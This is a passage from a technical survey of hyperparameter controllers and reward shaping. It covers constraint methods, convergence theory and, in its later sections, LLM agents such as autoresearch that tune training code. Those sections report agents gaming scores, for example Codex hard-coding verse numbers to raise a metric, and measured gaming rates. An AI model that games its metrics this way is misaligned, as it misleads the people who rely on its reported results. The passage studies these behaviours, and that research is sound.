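Ni and Kamgarpour therefore shorten the steps near a threshold so that no margin shrinks by more than half in one update. At 1.572 the margin is 0.028, so the controller could go no higher than 1.586 in the next update. They proved that, with high probability, every policy in the training run stays at least a fixed multiple of $\eta$ inside the thresholds. The proof requires a safe starting policy and enough samples to estimate the margins accurately. In a gridworld test, their method stayed within the limits without the manual step-size tuning that the earlier fixed-step barrier method needed.

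A range for a hyperparameter is a much easier constraint, since the program can calculate $1.6-\tau$ exactly. The difficulties return if the designer wants to limit a measured quantity instead, such as the validation loss.

In their theorem, Ni and Kamgarpour treat the barrier's effect on the best policy as an error, which a smaller $\eta$ reduces. In the quadratic example, however, that error is the only reason the barrier helps. Shrinking $\eta$ to zero would return the controller to 1.2, the setting that maximizes the faulty reward.

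### Adaptive penalties

A designer can also let the controller cross a limit but penalize it when it does. With the bonus of $2\tau$, suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ times the distance above 1.6. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the reward peaks at 1.75, still outside the range. At $\lambda = 0.8$ or above, it peaks at 1.6. An adaptive penalty finds a suitable $\lambda$ by raising it after violations and lowering it otherwise. With the bonus of $0.4\tau$, there is no lasting violation to penalize, so the peak stays at 1.2.

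Ikponmwoba and Owoyele (2026), in *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning*, used this method for a controller that chooses between two programs for simulating combustion. One is accurate but slow, and the other is fast but sometimes wrong. The controller's reward is

$$r_k = -C_k - \lambda \max(0,\, E_k - \varepsilon)$$

where $C_k$ is the computing time relative to the slow program, $E_k$ is the error and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ is the tolerance. After a training episode with average violation $\bar\nu$, the penalty weight changes to

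$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + 0.001(\bar\nu - 0.0001),\; 0,\; 100\big)$$

The clip is itself a projection, which stops the weight from growing without limit.

Simulations with the controller ran about three times as fast on average as those that used the slow program throughout. In four representative cases, the controller's errors in predicted ignition time were between 0.4% and 2.6%, compared with 5% to 45% for the fast program alone.

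This is good evidence that a learned controller can balance speed and accuracy, but weaker evidence for the adaptive penalty. The penalty's weight starts at 1 and changes very slowly. Ikponmwoba and Owoyele give the running time for 100,000 training steps, and episodes last at least about 100 steps, which allows roughly 1,000 updates. Even if errors exceeded the tolerance by 0.1 on average, a hundred times the tolerance, the weight would rise only to about 1.1. At that weight, an error of 0.01 lowers the controller's reward by about 0.01, while using the slow program lowers it by about 1.

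The penalty therefore probably acted as a nearly constant and rather lenient charge. The reported temperature errors fit this, since they range up to about 108 K, while 0.1% of 2,500 K is only 2.5 K. (A slightly mistimed ignition can cause a large temperature error for a short time, so the simulations may still be useful.)

An adaptive penalty also needs a way to measure violations. Ikponmwoba and Owoyele compared each result with a precomputed, high-accuracy solution. A hyperparameter controller has no such reference for performance on new data, so the penalty could enforce a limit on the hyperparameter or the validation loss, but not on the intended objective.

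#### Barriers compared with adaptive penalties

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a log barrier with an adaptive penalty. They used each method to train a language model to give more helpful answers while keeping a harmlessness score above a threshold. They trained only eight parameters and ran each method for 300 iterations with three random seeds.

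| Method | Policies below the threshold | Final helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | 0% | 2.74 |
| Adaptive penalty | 43.5% | 2.94 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39, so the barrier achieved a little under two thirds of the penalty method's improvement. The penalty method repeatedly crossed the threshold because its weight rises only after a violation. Chen and colleagues' barrier acts earlier, and they made it more cautious by using a low estimate of the remaining margin.

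They also required the randomly altered policies tried during training to stay within the limits. A hyperparameter controller that explores at random needs the same constraint, because a barrier on the mean alone doesn't keep every draw in range. With a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of its draws would exceed a limit of 1.6. Clamping the draws solves this for a simple range.

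The experiment shows that a barrier can keep a score above a threshold, but not that the score measures harm correctly. Existing reward models simulated the human judgments and also supplied the scores in the table, so a policy that had learned to exploit the harmlessness model would have looked safe.

### Projecting the policy's weights

Sometimes a designer can test whether a policy is safe but can't write the limit as a range for one number. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, apply projection to the weights of the policy network. If ordinary training proposes the update $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$, their method looks for the nearest update that meets the safety constraints:

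$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|\Delta - \Delta_{\text{raw}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta + \Delta) \le 0$$

Here $g$ measures how much the policy violates each constraint. The method estimates $g$ near the current weights from a few recent updates, adds a safety margin for the error in that estimate, and tests the new policy before accepting it.

In a simple test, a network learned to fit a wavy curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4. The network followed the curve where it could and levelled off at 1.4 where the curve went higher, much as projection holds a hyperparameter at its limit. A network trained instead with a fixed penalty crossed the limit.

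The second test is closer to the problem of a faulty reward. Cao and colleagues trained a controller for a simple moving object to imitate a deliberately bad expert whose aggressive, noisy actions made the object unstable from many starting positions. Projection did not correct this bad target, and the controller still moved towards the expert's behaviour, but it stabilized the object from the positions where a known safe controller could.

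The method needs a safe initial controller and a mathematical test of stability. For hyperparameters, an ordinary schedule could serve as the initial controller, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a partly trained model will do well on new data.

### A temperature that stayed within its limits

*Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (Pan, 2026) describes training that collapsed while the hyperparameter stayed within its allowed range, which shows that limits can be too wide. The controller followed a fixed rule, not a learned policy, so this isn't an example of a policy gaming its reward.

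Pan used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. An older copy of the model, the sampler, generated the practice answers, an arrangement large training systems often use to save time. The hyperparameter was the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the sampler chooses words. The controller could set it anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2.

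The sampler generated eight answers to each problem. A mix of right and wrong answers is useful for training because the model can learn from the difference. When fewer than 55% of problems had mixed results, the controller compared a slightly higher and a slightly lower temperature, then moved the temperature by 0.05 towards whichever gave mixed results on more problems. It waited at least eight steps between moves and reset the temperature to 0.8 whenever the sampler received new weights.

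When the sampler was updated every 96 steps, the controller raised the temperature to between 1.0 and 1.05 in later cycles, and accuracy still ended within 0.01 of that of a run with the temperature fixed at 0.8. With updates every 192 steps, the controller again raised the temperature to 1.05, but accuracy collapsed to 0.19 by step 300.

This was a single run, but Pan's runs with fixed temperatures support the explanation that the temperature was too high for such an old sampler. With updates every 192 steps, all three runs at 1.0 collapsed, while all four at 0.8 stayed stable and finished with accuracies between 0.84 and 0.86. A run at 0.9 dipped once and recovered. So an upper limit of 0.8 would probably have prevented the collapse, while 1.05 was safe with more frequent updates.

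The controller also had a safeguard that blocked moves away from 1.0 when the sampler and the model had grown too far apart. But 1.0 was itself unsafe in this setting. The controller started each cycle at 0.8, so most of the harmful increase was a move towards 1.0, which the safeguard allowed. The safeguard apparently didn't trigger anyway, since Pan describes the measured gap as below its threshold.

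### Who sets the limits

The designer usually chooses the limits by hand. Pan's results show why a range that works in one setup may fail in another, and Guardian's code shows that limits can be inconsistent even within one program.

Some limits can come from measurements of the model instead. Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, derives a maximum step size for models trained with cross-entropy:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi}{\Delta}$$

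To find $\Delta$, the program calculates how quickly each class score changes as the weights move in the step's direction, and subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. If $\Delta$ doubles, the maximum step halves. As long as the scores change roughly linearly, a Taylor approximation of the loss can be made as accurate as needed within the maximum step by adding terms, but this is not guaranteed for larger steps.

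Sao tested the limit by training six small networks and then taking one step of varying size. No network collapsed when the step was below the limit, and collapses began above it. A controller that enforced the limit also survived sudden learning-rate increases of up to 10,000 times, which ordinary gradient clipping did not. When Sao used the formula to set the learning rate throughout training, a standard image classifier reached 85.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.6% for the best fixed rate. The comparison doesn't include a well-tuned schedule, which would be harder to beat.

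This kind of limit protects against sudden instability, but a short-sighted controller tends to cut the learning rate too early, so its steps would always be below the maximum. It needs a minimum rate, though a constant minimum can also hurt training. In the earlier two-direction example of short-horizon bias, a minimum of 1.0 would rule out the short-sighted choice of 0.1, but also the best schedule, which dropped to 0.1 for the last ten steps. To allow that schedule, the minimum would have to fall near the end of the run.

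A designer can also look for safe limits by training with several fixed values and measuring each model on data that the controller's reward doesn't use. This is the most direct evidence, but it doesn't show what happens when a controller changes the value during training. In the same two-direction example, a rate of 0.1 for 90 steps and then 1.0 for ten gives a final loss of 1.87, which is worse than using either rate throughout. The designer should therefore also test some changing schedules, including deliberately bad ones, before relying on the limits.

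## Moving the hyperparameter slowly: what two-timescale convergence guarantees

Besides limiting the values a controller can set for a hyperparameter, a designer can limit how fast the hyperparameter changes, so that the trainee has time to adapt to each value. Atri's theorem on the convergence of Guardian's temperature relies on this. The proof uses two-timescale stochastic approximation, a theory that goes back to a 1997 paper by Vivek Borkar.

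### How the theory works

Stochastic approximation is the study of algorithms that take many small, noisy steps, such as gradient descent on random batches. The two-timescale version links two of these algorithms. In *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (2024), Borkar restates the original setup. With $w$ for the trainee's weights and $\tau$ for the hyperparameter, it is

$$w_{n+1} = w_n + a_n\big[h(w_n,\tau_n) + \text{noise}\big]$$
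$$\tau_{n+1} = \tau_n + b_n\big[g(w_n,\tau_n) + \text{noise}\big]$$

Here $h$ is the average direction of ordinary training, $g$ is the average direction of the controller's updates, and the noise averages zero. The step sizes have to satisfy

$$\sum a_n = \sum b_n = \infty, \qquad \sum (a_n^2 + b_n^2) < \infty, \qquad \frac{b_n}{a_n} \to 0$$

The infinite sums ensure that neither algorithm stalls before it reaches its destination. The finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. The last condition makes the ratio of the controller's step size to the trainee's shrink to zero. For example, $a_n = n^{-2/3}$ and $b_n = 1/n$ satisfy all three conditions. The controller's step size is then a tenth of the trainee's at step 1,000 and a hundredth at step 1,000,000. A fixed ratio, however small, doesn't satisfy the last condition.

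*Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) explains the motivation with a program that calls a second iterative algorithm as a subroutine. The program could run the subroutine almost to convergence before each of its own steps. Different step sizes have nearly the same effect while both algorithms run at once. During the time the weights need to settle, the hyperparameter hardly moves, so the weights approach the point $w^*(\tau)$ where they would end up if $\tau$ were fixed. By the time $\tau$ has moved noticeably, the weights have caught up. In the long run, we can therefore replace $w$ with $w^*(\tau)$, and the path of the hyperparameter approaches a solution of the differential equation

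$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = g\big(w^*(\tau), \tau\big)$$

If $w^*(\tau)$ is unique and stable for every $\tau$, and the equation settles at the same point $\tau^*$ from every starting value, then with probability one the weights converge to $w^*(\tau^*)$ and the hyperparameter converges to $\tau^*$. Borkar also assumes that $h$ and $g$ change at a limited rate and that the weights and hyperparameter stay bounded.

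### Guardian's theorem

Atri applies this theory to the attention temperature. Let $\bar R(\tau)$ be the average shaped reward once the weights have settled at temperature $\tau$. The theorem has five premises:

1. Projection keeps $\tau$ in its allowed range.
2. The controller's step sizes satisfy the conditions above, including the vanishing ratio.
3. With the weights held fixed, the slope of the reward is bounded and changes at a limited rate.
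4. The weights track a stable set $w^*(\tau)$ that varies slowly with $\tau$.
5. The controller's estimate of the slope of $\bar R$ is correct on average and has bounded variance, or its bias vanishes over time.

Under these assumptions, $\tau$ follows the slope of $\bar R$ and approaches equilibrium values of the differential equation. If $\bar R$ is strictly concave, meaning that its slope always decreases as $\tau$ increases, there is only one such value, the temperature with the highest average shaped reward.

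The printed equation has a small error. It projects the slope itself onto the temperature's range, which would turn a slope of zero into 0.3 and keep the temperature rising forever. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) uses the correct form, in which projection removes only movement that would leave the range.

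A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns the shaped reward. In the quadratic example, $J = -(\tau-1)^2$ and $R = J + 0.4\tau$, so the slope of $R$ is $2(1.2-\tau)$. This reward is strictly concave, and a controller that met all the premises would converge to 1.2, although the best setting is 1.0. Starting from 0.3, the differential equation gives

$$\tau(t) = 1.2 - 0.9\,e^{-2t}$$

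The hyperparameter passes 1.0 at about $t = 0.75$ and keeps going. Smaller steps delay its arrival at 1.2 but don't change the destination.

### The one-step lemma

Atri also proves a lemma about a single step. Suppose the controller moves $\tau$ by $\alpha$, and the move is in the direction that raises the reward with probability $p$. Let $g$ now be the slope of the reward, and let $L$ limit how quickly that slope changes. The expected gain in reward is then at least

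$$(2p-1)\,\alpha\,|g| - \tfrac{L}{2}\alpha^2$$

At $\tau = 1$ in the quadratic example, $g = 0.4$ and $L = 2$. If $p = 0.6$, the bound is positive for any step below 0.08. The table shows the results for a step of 0.04.

| Move | Probability | Change in $R$ | Change in $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.04 | 0.6 | +0.0144 | −0.0016 |
| Down to 0.96 | 0.4 | −0.0176 | −0.0016 |
| Average | | +0.0016 | −0.0016 |

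The expected reward rises, as the lemma promises, but the model gets worse whichever way the controller moves.

Guardian might not satisfy the lemma's condition that $p$ exceed one half. If every reward is negative and there is no baseline, REINFORCE moves the mean away from every draw. Draws fall above and below the mean equally often, so the direction is right only half the time, even in a correct implementation. REINFORCE still improves the mean on average because steps in the right direction are slightly larger, but the lemma depends only on the direction of the steps.

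### Comparing the premises with the code

Atri writes that all five premises hold in Guardian's training loop. The printed code keeps the temperature in a fixed range, as one premise requires, but there are reasons in the code to doubt the other four.

The code changes the temperature by 0.03 times a scale factor, `beta`, times the drawn action. `beta` defaults to 1, and Atri describes it as "ramped". A ramp usually rises to a constant value, in which case the squared steps would add up to infinity. The trainee's learning rate, meanwhile, falls to 5–10% of its peak. With `beta` constant, the controller's steps would therefore become 10 to 20 times larger relative to the trainee's, while the theorem requires them to become smaller. Atri justifies the method on the grounds that the controller's steps are tiny. Tiny steps may keep the weights approximately settled, but if their size stays constant,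 the temperature will fluctuate instead of converging.

The reward isn't smooth in the way the third premise requires. The attention layers treat every temperature below 0.6 as 0.6, so the reward is flat between 0.3 and 0.6 and its slope can jump at 0.6. The flat stretch also keeps the reward from being strictly concave over the whole range, so the guarantee of a single best temperature doesn't apply to this code.

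In the theorem, the controller moves the temperature $\tau$ directly along an estimated slope, but in the code, a policy network draws a change in temperature and REINFORCE updates the network's weights. The trainee, the temperature and the policy network all change at once, while the theorem covers only the first two. Even after the policy stopped learning, its draws would keep moving the temperature at random unless it had also learned to make them less variable. The fifth premise fails because the gradient error in the printed code prevents the reward from affecting the average draw.

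The code declares the temperature a trainable weight. If the ordinary optimizer also updates it, the temperature moves on the fast timescale too, towards lower training loss. The optimizer could then undo the changes made by Guardian before its next action.

We can't settle these questions without the unreleased training program, which would show how `beta` changed, how often Guardian acted and whether the optimizer's parameter list included the temperature. A log of the temperature just before and after each of Guardian's actions would show how much of the temperature change came from Guardian.

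### The benefit of letting the weights settle

If the weights have time to settle, the validation loss reflects a setting's long-run effect instead of its immediate one. This could reduce short-horizon bias for a setting like attention temperature. It would also close the loophole in Guardian's improvement bonus. When the weights have settled and the temperature barely moves, the loss stops changing, so the controller has no rises and falls to exploit.

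To get this benefit, the controller has to include the weights' response when it estimates the slope. Suppose the weights settle at $w = \tau$ and the reward is

$$R(\tau; w) = -(w-1)^2 - (\tau - w - 0.5)^2$$

Once the weights settle, the second term is always −0.25, so the best setting is $\tau = 1$. But if the controller changes $\tau$ slightly and measures the reward before the weights respond, it measures a slope of 1 at every setting, so it will keep raising $\tau$ until it hits the upper limit, no matter how slowly it moves. If Guardian uses the reward measured right after each action, its estimate of the slope of $\bar R$ would be biased for the same reason, and smaller steps wouldn't remove the bias.

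In *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026) use an inner loop to train a control policy in a simulator and an outer loop to adjust the simulator's parameters so that the policy performs better in the real world. To find the slope of real-world performance with respect to these parameters, they calculate how the trained policy would change if the parameters changed. They proved that, under their assumptions, the parameters approach stationary points, where this slope is zero. The inner policy doesn't need to converge between outer steps, as long as it learns on a faster timescale than the outer loop.

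In one test, the simulator started with a quadcopter at half its true mass, and a second copy of the simulator with the true mass stood in for the real world. The outer loop closed the performance gap, but the estimated mass settled at the wrong value. This fits the theorem, because the outer loop optimized performance, not the simulator's accuracy.

This guarantee is more useful than Guardian's because the outer objective is the designer's actual goal, which a hyperparameter controller can't measure. The proof also requires each inner solution to be isolated from any others, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may nearly fail in large networks with redundant parameters.

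### Why the weights may not settle

Singh and colleagues avoid multiple solutions by assuming that the average fast update is a contraction, which means it brings any two sets of weights closer together by at least a fixed factor. Ordinary neural-network training can't satisfy this assumption. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives different weights that compute the same function. If the average update leaves one set of weights unchanged, it also leaves the other unchanged, so the distance between them doesn't shrink.

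Borkar extends the theory to cases with several resting points, such as gradient descent on a non-convex loss. The hyperparameter then no longer follows a single differential equation. At each value of $\tau$ it has a set of possible directions, depending on where the weights have gone, and Borkar calls finding a rule for choosing among them an open challenge. For a neural network, $\bar R(\tau)$ may therefore not be a single well-defined curve.

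Even with a unique solution, convergence can be slow. With step sizes $n^{-2/3}$ and $1/n$, Singh and colleagues prove that the gap between the weights and $w^*(\tau)$ shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. At that rate, making the gap ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many steps. They prove faster rates under stronger conditions.

The settled loss can also be the wrong measure for a finite run. In the earlier two-direction example, the loss eventually settles at about 0.50 with a learning rate of 1.0 and 0.03 with a rate of 0.1, but the lower rate needs about 720 steps to overtake the higher one. In a run of 100 steps, a controller that compared the settled losses would choose 0.1, which is too low for that run. A short-sighted controller makes the same mistake. For Guardian's language model, fully settled weights might also have memorized much of the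 small training corpus.

#### Update intervals in AMFT

*AMFT* (He, Feng and Li, 2025) tests different update intervals for a controller that weights two losses while a 7-billion-parameter language model trains on mathematics. One loss is for imitating worked solutions, and the other is for reinforcement learning on correct answers. Every $K$ steps, the controller estimates how the weight on imitation affects the score on validation problems and moves the weight in the direction that raises the score. A separate rule adjusts the weight at every step to keep the randomness of the model's answers near a target.

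| Steps between updates, $K$ | Updates in 500 steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 60.9% |
| 10 | 50 | 61.1% |
| 20 | 25 | 61.3% |
| 50 | 10 | 60.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 59.3% |

He and colleagues say that frequent updates are noisy, while infrequent ones leave the controller lagging behind the model. The decline after 20 steps fits this explanation. The differences among the first three rows could be chance, since they are small and the sweep gives only one score for each interval.

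The sweep is weaker evidence about letting weights settle. The controller's learning rates stayed the same, so with an interval of 100 it made only five updates and had less opportunity to move the weight. A longer interval also didn't make the meta-gradient account for more training steps, because AMFT calculates it by differentiating through a single step, whatever the interval. A controller trained with REINFORCE might have a different best interval, because its reward estimates are noisier and depend on when it measures the loss.

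### Stopping early

A slow controller can also avoid harm because the run ends before it reaches the wrong setting. In the quadratic example, suppose a controller starts at 0.3 and follows the exact slope of $R$ with step size $0.1/n$. It passes 1.0 around step 860 and reaches 1.07 by step 8,030, the length of Guardian's run. With half the step size, it reaches only 0.86 by the same step. In both cases the end of the run limits how far the controller optimizes the proxy, but nothing makes it stop near 1.0.

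Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for when to stop. They describe a policy by its visit counts, with later visits discounted. Its total reward is the dot product of the visit counts and a vector of rewards, so the angle between two reward vectors measures how much the rewards disagree. The designer doesn't know the true reward but assumes that its angle to the proxy is at most $\varphi$. Training should stop when the next change in policy would give

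$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved in visit counts}} < \|R\|\sin\varphi$$

where $\|R\|$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, leaving out any part that can't affect how policies rank.

If the proxy has length 1 and the maximum angle is 30°, the threshold is 0.5. A move that gains 0.6 per unit of distance makes an angle of about 53° with the proxy. The true reward is at most 30° farther from the move, for a total of 83°. That is less than a right angle, so the true reward must rise. A move that gains only 0.4 makes an angle of about 66° with the proxy, so the total could be 96° and the true reward could fall.

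As training continues, the gain per unit of distance tends to shrink, because the possible visit counts form a shape with flat faces. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn away from the proxy's direction and move along the face. If the gain always shrinks, the rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true reward along the training path.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grid worlds, with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. The true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments without early stopping, and in none with the stopping rule. But the rule stopped training before any possible true reward could fall, even when the actual one was still rising, so it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the assumed angle is too small, the rule may give no protection.

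The theorem covers policies with finitely many states and actions, but a similar rule works for the quadratic example. Suppose the designer assumes that the slope of the bonus, which is actually 0.4, is at most $B$. As long as the slope of $R$ is greater than $B$, $J$ must still be rising, so the controller should stop when the slope of $R$ falls to $B$.

| Assumed maximum slope, $B$ | Controller stops at | $J$ |
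|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.09 |

A cautious bound gives up some of the improvement, while a bound that is too low lets the controller go past the best setting.

The designer of a hyperparameter controller usually wrote the bonus terms and can track the plain validation loss alongside the shaped reward. If the reward keeps rising while that loss gets worse, the designer can freeze the hyperparameter at an earlier value and let the trainee finish training. If the controller fits noise in the validation set, that would show up only on separate held-out data.

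## Language-model agents that tune training scripts

A language-model agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands on its own, can tune a training run by rewriting its code. The best-known version is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in early 2026. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent edits a training script, for instance to change the learning rate, the optimizer or the network's architecture.
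2. The script trains a small language model for exactly five minutes.
3. Evaluation code measures the model's loss on validation text, in bits per byte. This unit stays comparable if the agent changes the model's vocabulary.
4. If the score beats the previous best, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the earlier version.

According to techntrek (2026), the agent may edit only the training script, not the data-loading or evaluation code, and may not install new packages. Karpathy's announcement, reposted in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List), describes the agent building up a series of saved improvements in this way.

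The rule for keeping changes accepts some useless ones. An agent can complete nearly 100 five-minute runs in eight hours. Suppose none of its edits makes any difference and the scores vary only by chance. The second run then has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a record, the third 1 in 3, and so on. Over 100 runs these chances add up to 4.2, so the agent would keep about four changes that did nothing.

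The five-minute limit can also cause short-horizon bias, since the settings that win after five minutes may lose in a run of several days.

### What the agent shares with a small controller

*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes the loop in reinforcement learning terms. Each code edit is an action, the validation score is the reward, and the record of past experiments is the memory. The paper also proves that the agent converges to the lowest validation score achievable among the configurations it can reach. Like Guardian's theorem, this result applies to the proxy, not to the loss on new data.

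The main differences are in what the agent can see and do:

| | Small controller | Autoresearch agent |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Every few training steps | Between training runs |
| What it observes | A few measurements | The script, its output and past results |
| What it can change | One or a few hyperparameters | Any line of the script |
| How it improves | Reward-driven updates to its weights | Keeping edits that score better, usually with fixed weights |

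A numeric range can't constrain an agent that can edit the training script. If the script clamps the attention temperature between 0.3 and 1.6, the agent can edit the clamp or replace the attention mechanism altogether. In autoresearch, the closest equivalent to a range is the rule about which files the agent may change. This rule protects the calculation of the score but puts few limits on how the agent can change the script to raise it.

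The agent in *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) has even more freedom. It edits the code and data used to train a 30-billion-parameter model, including the amount of each kind of data.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) used autoresearch to compare language-model agents with two classical search methods, CMA-ES and TPE. The classical methods consistently won when the list of hyperparameters and the computing budget were fixed. Letting the agents edit the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Centaur, a hybrid of the two approaches, got the best results, even with a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters. The experiments date from March 2026, and the strongest current models may do better.

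### Generalizers and metric-maximizers

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues tested what two agents do when a score has loopholes in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (July 2026). The task came from their product, which checks Quran recitation from memory. Each agent had to write a program that takes an automatic transcript, works out which verses the person recited and divides the words among them. The program also had to reject recordings that weren't recitations. The task didn't involve training a model, so the study is evidence about the loop of revising code against a score, not about hyperparameters.

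The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better. A program that rejects everything scores 2.0. The agents were Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent did three runs, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour.

In the first study, the agents optimized their score on the same 258 recordings that the researchers used to judge them. When a program made a mistake, the error report included the correct verse numbers.

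| Agent | Final scores | Experiments per run | Verse numbers written into the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.062–0.088 | 12–13 | 0 |
| Codex | 0.005–0.010 | 16–30 | 19–41 |

Both agents arrived at the same general method. After 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044. It gained the rest of its lead later, largely by adding special cases for individual recordings, which the instructions did not prohibit. Claude Code refused to add such cases and stopped when its progress stalled. Askarbekuly and colleagues call Codex's behaviour metric-maximizing and Claude Code's generalizing.

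Memorized answers raise the score without making the program better at its task, and Askarbekuly and colleagues count this as gaming. Their definition is broader than the one in the quadratic example, where gaming also made the result worse. The first study had no separate recordings for checking whether memorization also made the result worse.

#### Adding a held-out test

In the second study, the researchers gave the agents 151 recordings and kept 107 for a final test. They told both agents about the test, removed the correct answers from the error reports, and blocked each run from accessing the other runs' files.

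| Run | Optimized score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

The memorized verse numbers disappeared. Codex's average gap was still larger than Claude Code's, at 0.231 compared with 0.052, but one recording accounts for most of the difference. The test set had only two recordings that weren't recitations, and Codex lost 0.5 when its second program accepted one of them. Without that error, its average gap would be 0.065.

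Codex's programs were also better at the main task. Excluding rejection errors, their average test score was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code's (lower is better). The researchers had expected the opposite after the first study. They conclude that Codex's extra tuning was wasted effort but did no harm. This is plausible, but they tested only the final program from each run, so we can't tell whether an earlier version would have done better.

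Stopping early did not guarantee a good program either. In exploratory runs with two other agents, Cursor stopped after five to nine experiments and had the worst average test score on the main task.

Each agent had only three runs per study, all on one task, so these results are a weak basis for ranking agents. Askarbekuly and colleagues say their labels describe the programs in this experiment, not lasting traits of Claude Code or Codex. They changed four things at once in the second study, so the experiment can't show which change stopped the memorization.

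### How often agents game the score

Li, Jin and colleagues ran agents on 13 long machine-learning research tasks in *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026). In preliminary experiments, which were not a controlled comparison, the agents rarely gamed the score when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The researchers did find 41 runs with naturally occurring gaming, which human reviewers checked. This number isn't an estimate of how common gaming is, because the researchers were looking for such runs to build a benchmark.

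*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports gaming rates for agents that try to speed up GPU programs. The original agent's rate was 55%. Successive rewrites of the agent's code, selected by a numeric grade on other tasks, lowered the rate to 39% and then 32%. A human-designed comparison agent had a rate of 39%. Selection by a score therefore doesn't always increase gaming. However, 32% is still high, and it isn't clear from the experiment which rewrites caused the fall.

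### A reward that puts a price on time

Most autoresearch agents keep the same weights throughout. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead train the agent, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using PPO. They want it to earn as much reward as possible per second of computing time. If an attempt earns reward $r$ and takes $\delta$ seconds, the agent learns from

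$$\tilde r = r - \hat\rho\,\delta$$

where $\hat\rho$ is an estimate of the reward per second that a good policy earns. It acts as the price of a second.

One of their tests is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. For an attempt that reaches a validation loss of $L$, the reward before the charge for time is

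$$r = \begin{cases} (10-L) + 5 + 100\,\min(3.28-L,\;0.03) & \text{if } L \le 3.28 \\ \max(0,\;10-L) & \text{if } L > 3.28 \\ -10 & \text{if the attempt is invalid} \end{cases}$$

#### The target bonus and the cap

| Validation loss | Basic reward, $10-L$ | Target bonus | Bonus for further gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.30 | 6.70 | 0 | 0 | 6.70 |
| 3.28 | 6.72 | 5 | 0 | 11.72 |
| 3.27 | 6.73 | 5 | 1 | 12.73 |
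| 3.25 | 6.75 | 5 | 3 | 14.75 |
| 3.20 | 6.80 | 5 | 3 | 14.80 |

The basic reward is almost the same for a run that just misses the target as for one that reaches it, so the bonus of 5 gives the agent a reason to reach it. Between the target and a loss of 3.25, each further drop of 0.01 adds 1.01 to the reward. Below 3.25, the same drop adds only 0.01, because the further bonus counts at most 0.03 of improvement past the target. Without this cap, the further bonus for a loss of 3.20 would be 8 instead of 3, and the agent would have a strong incentive to spend time on improvements that the contest doesn't require.

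These bonuses depend on the loss an attempt reaches, not on how much it improves on the last attempt, so the agent can't gain reward by raising the loss and lowering it again, as a controller could with Guardian's bonus.

The jump at the target makes the reward sensitive to luck. A run that ends at a loss of 3.281 gets a reward of 6.72, while one that ends at 3.279 gets 11.82. If the loss varies by a few thousandths between repeated runs, the same script could get either reward.

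#### Why the price leaves out the bonuses

Tian and Yang estimate the price of a second from the basic reward alone, so that the target bonus can't inflate it. To see the effect, suppose the price comes from past runs that took 1,000 seconds and reached a loss of 3.25. Their basic reward was 6.75, which gives a price of 0.00675 per second. With the bonuses included, their reward was 14.75 and the price would be 0.01475. The agent then tries two scripts with these invented results:

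| Script | Loss | Time | Reward | After time, bonuses left out of price | After time, bonuses in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.25 | 1,000 s | 14.75 | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 3.27 | 850 s | 12.73 | 6.99 | 0.19 |

Under the agent's instructions, each 0.001 drop in loss is worth about 20 seconds of training time, until the loss reaches 3.25. At that rate, which leaves out the bonuses, script A's lower loss is worth 400 extra seconds. A takes only 150 seconds longer than script B, so it is the better script. Including the bonuses in the rate would have made B the winner and taught the agent to rush.

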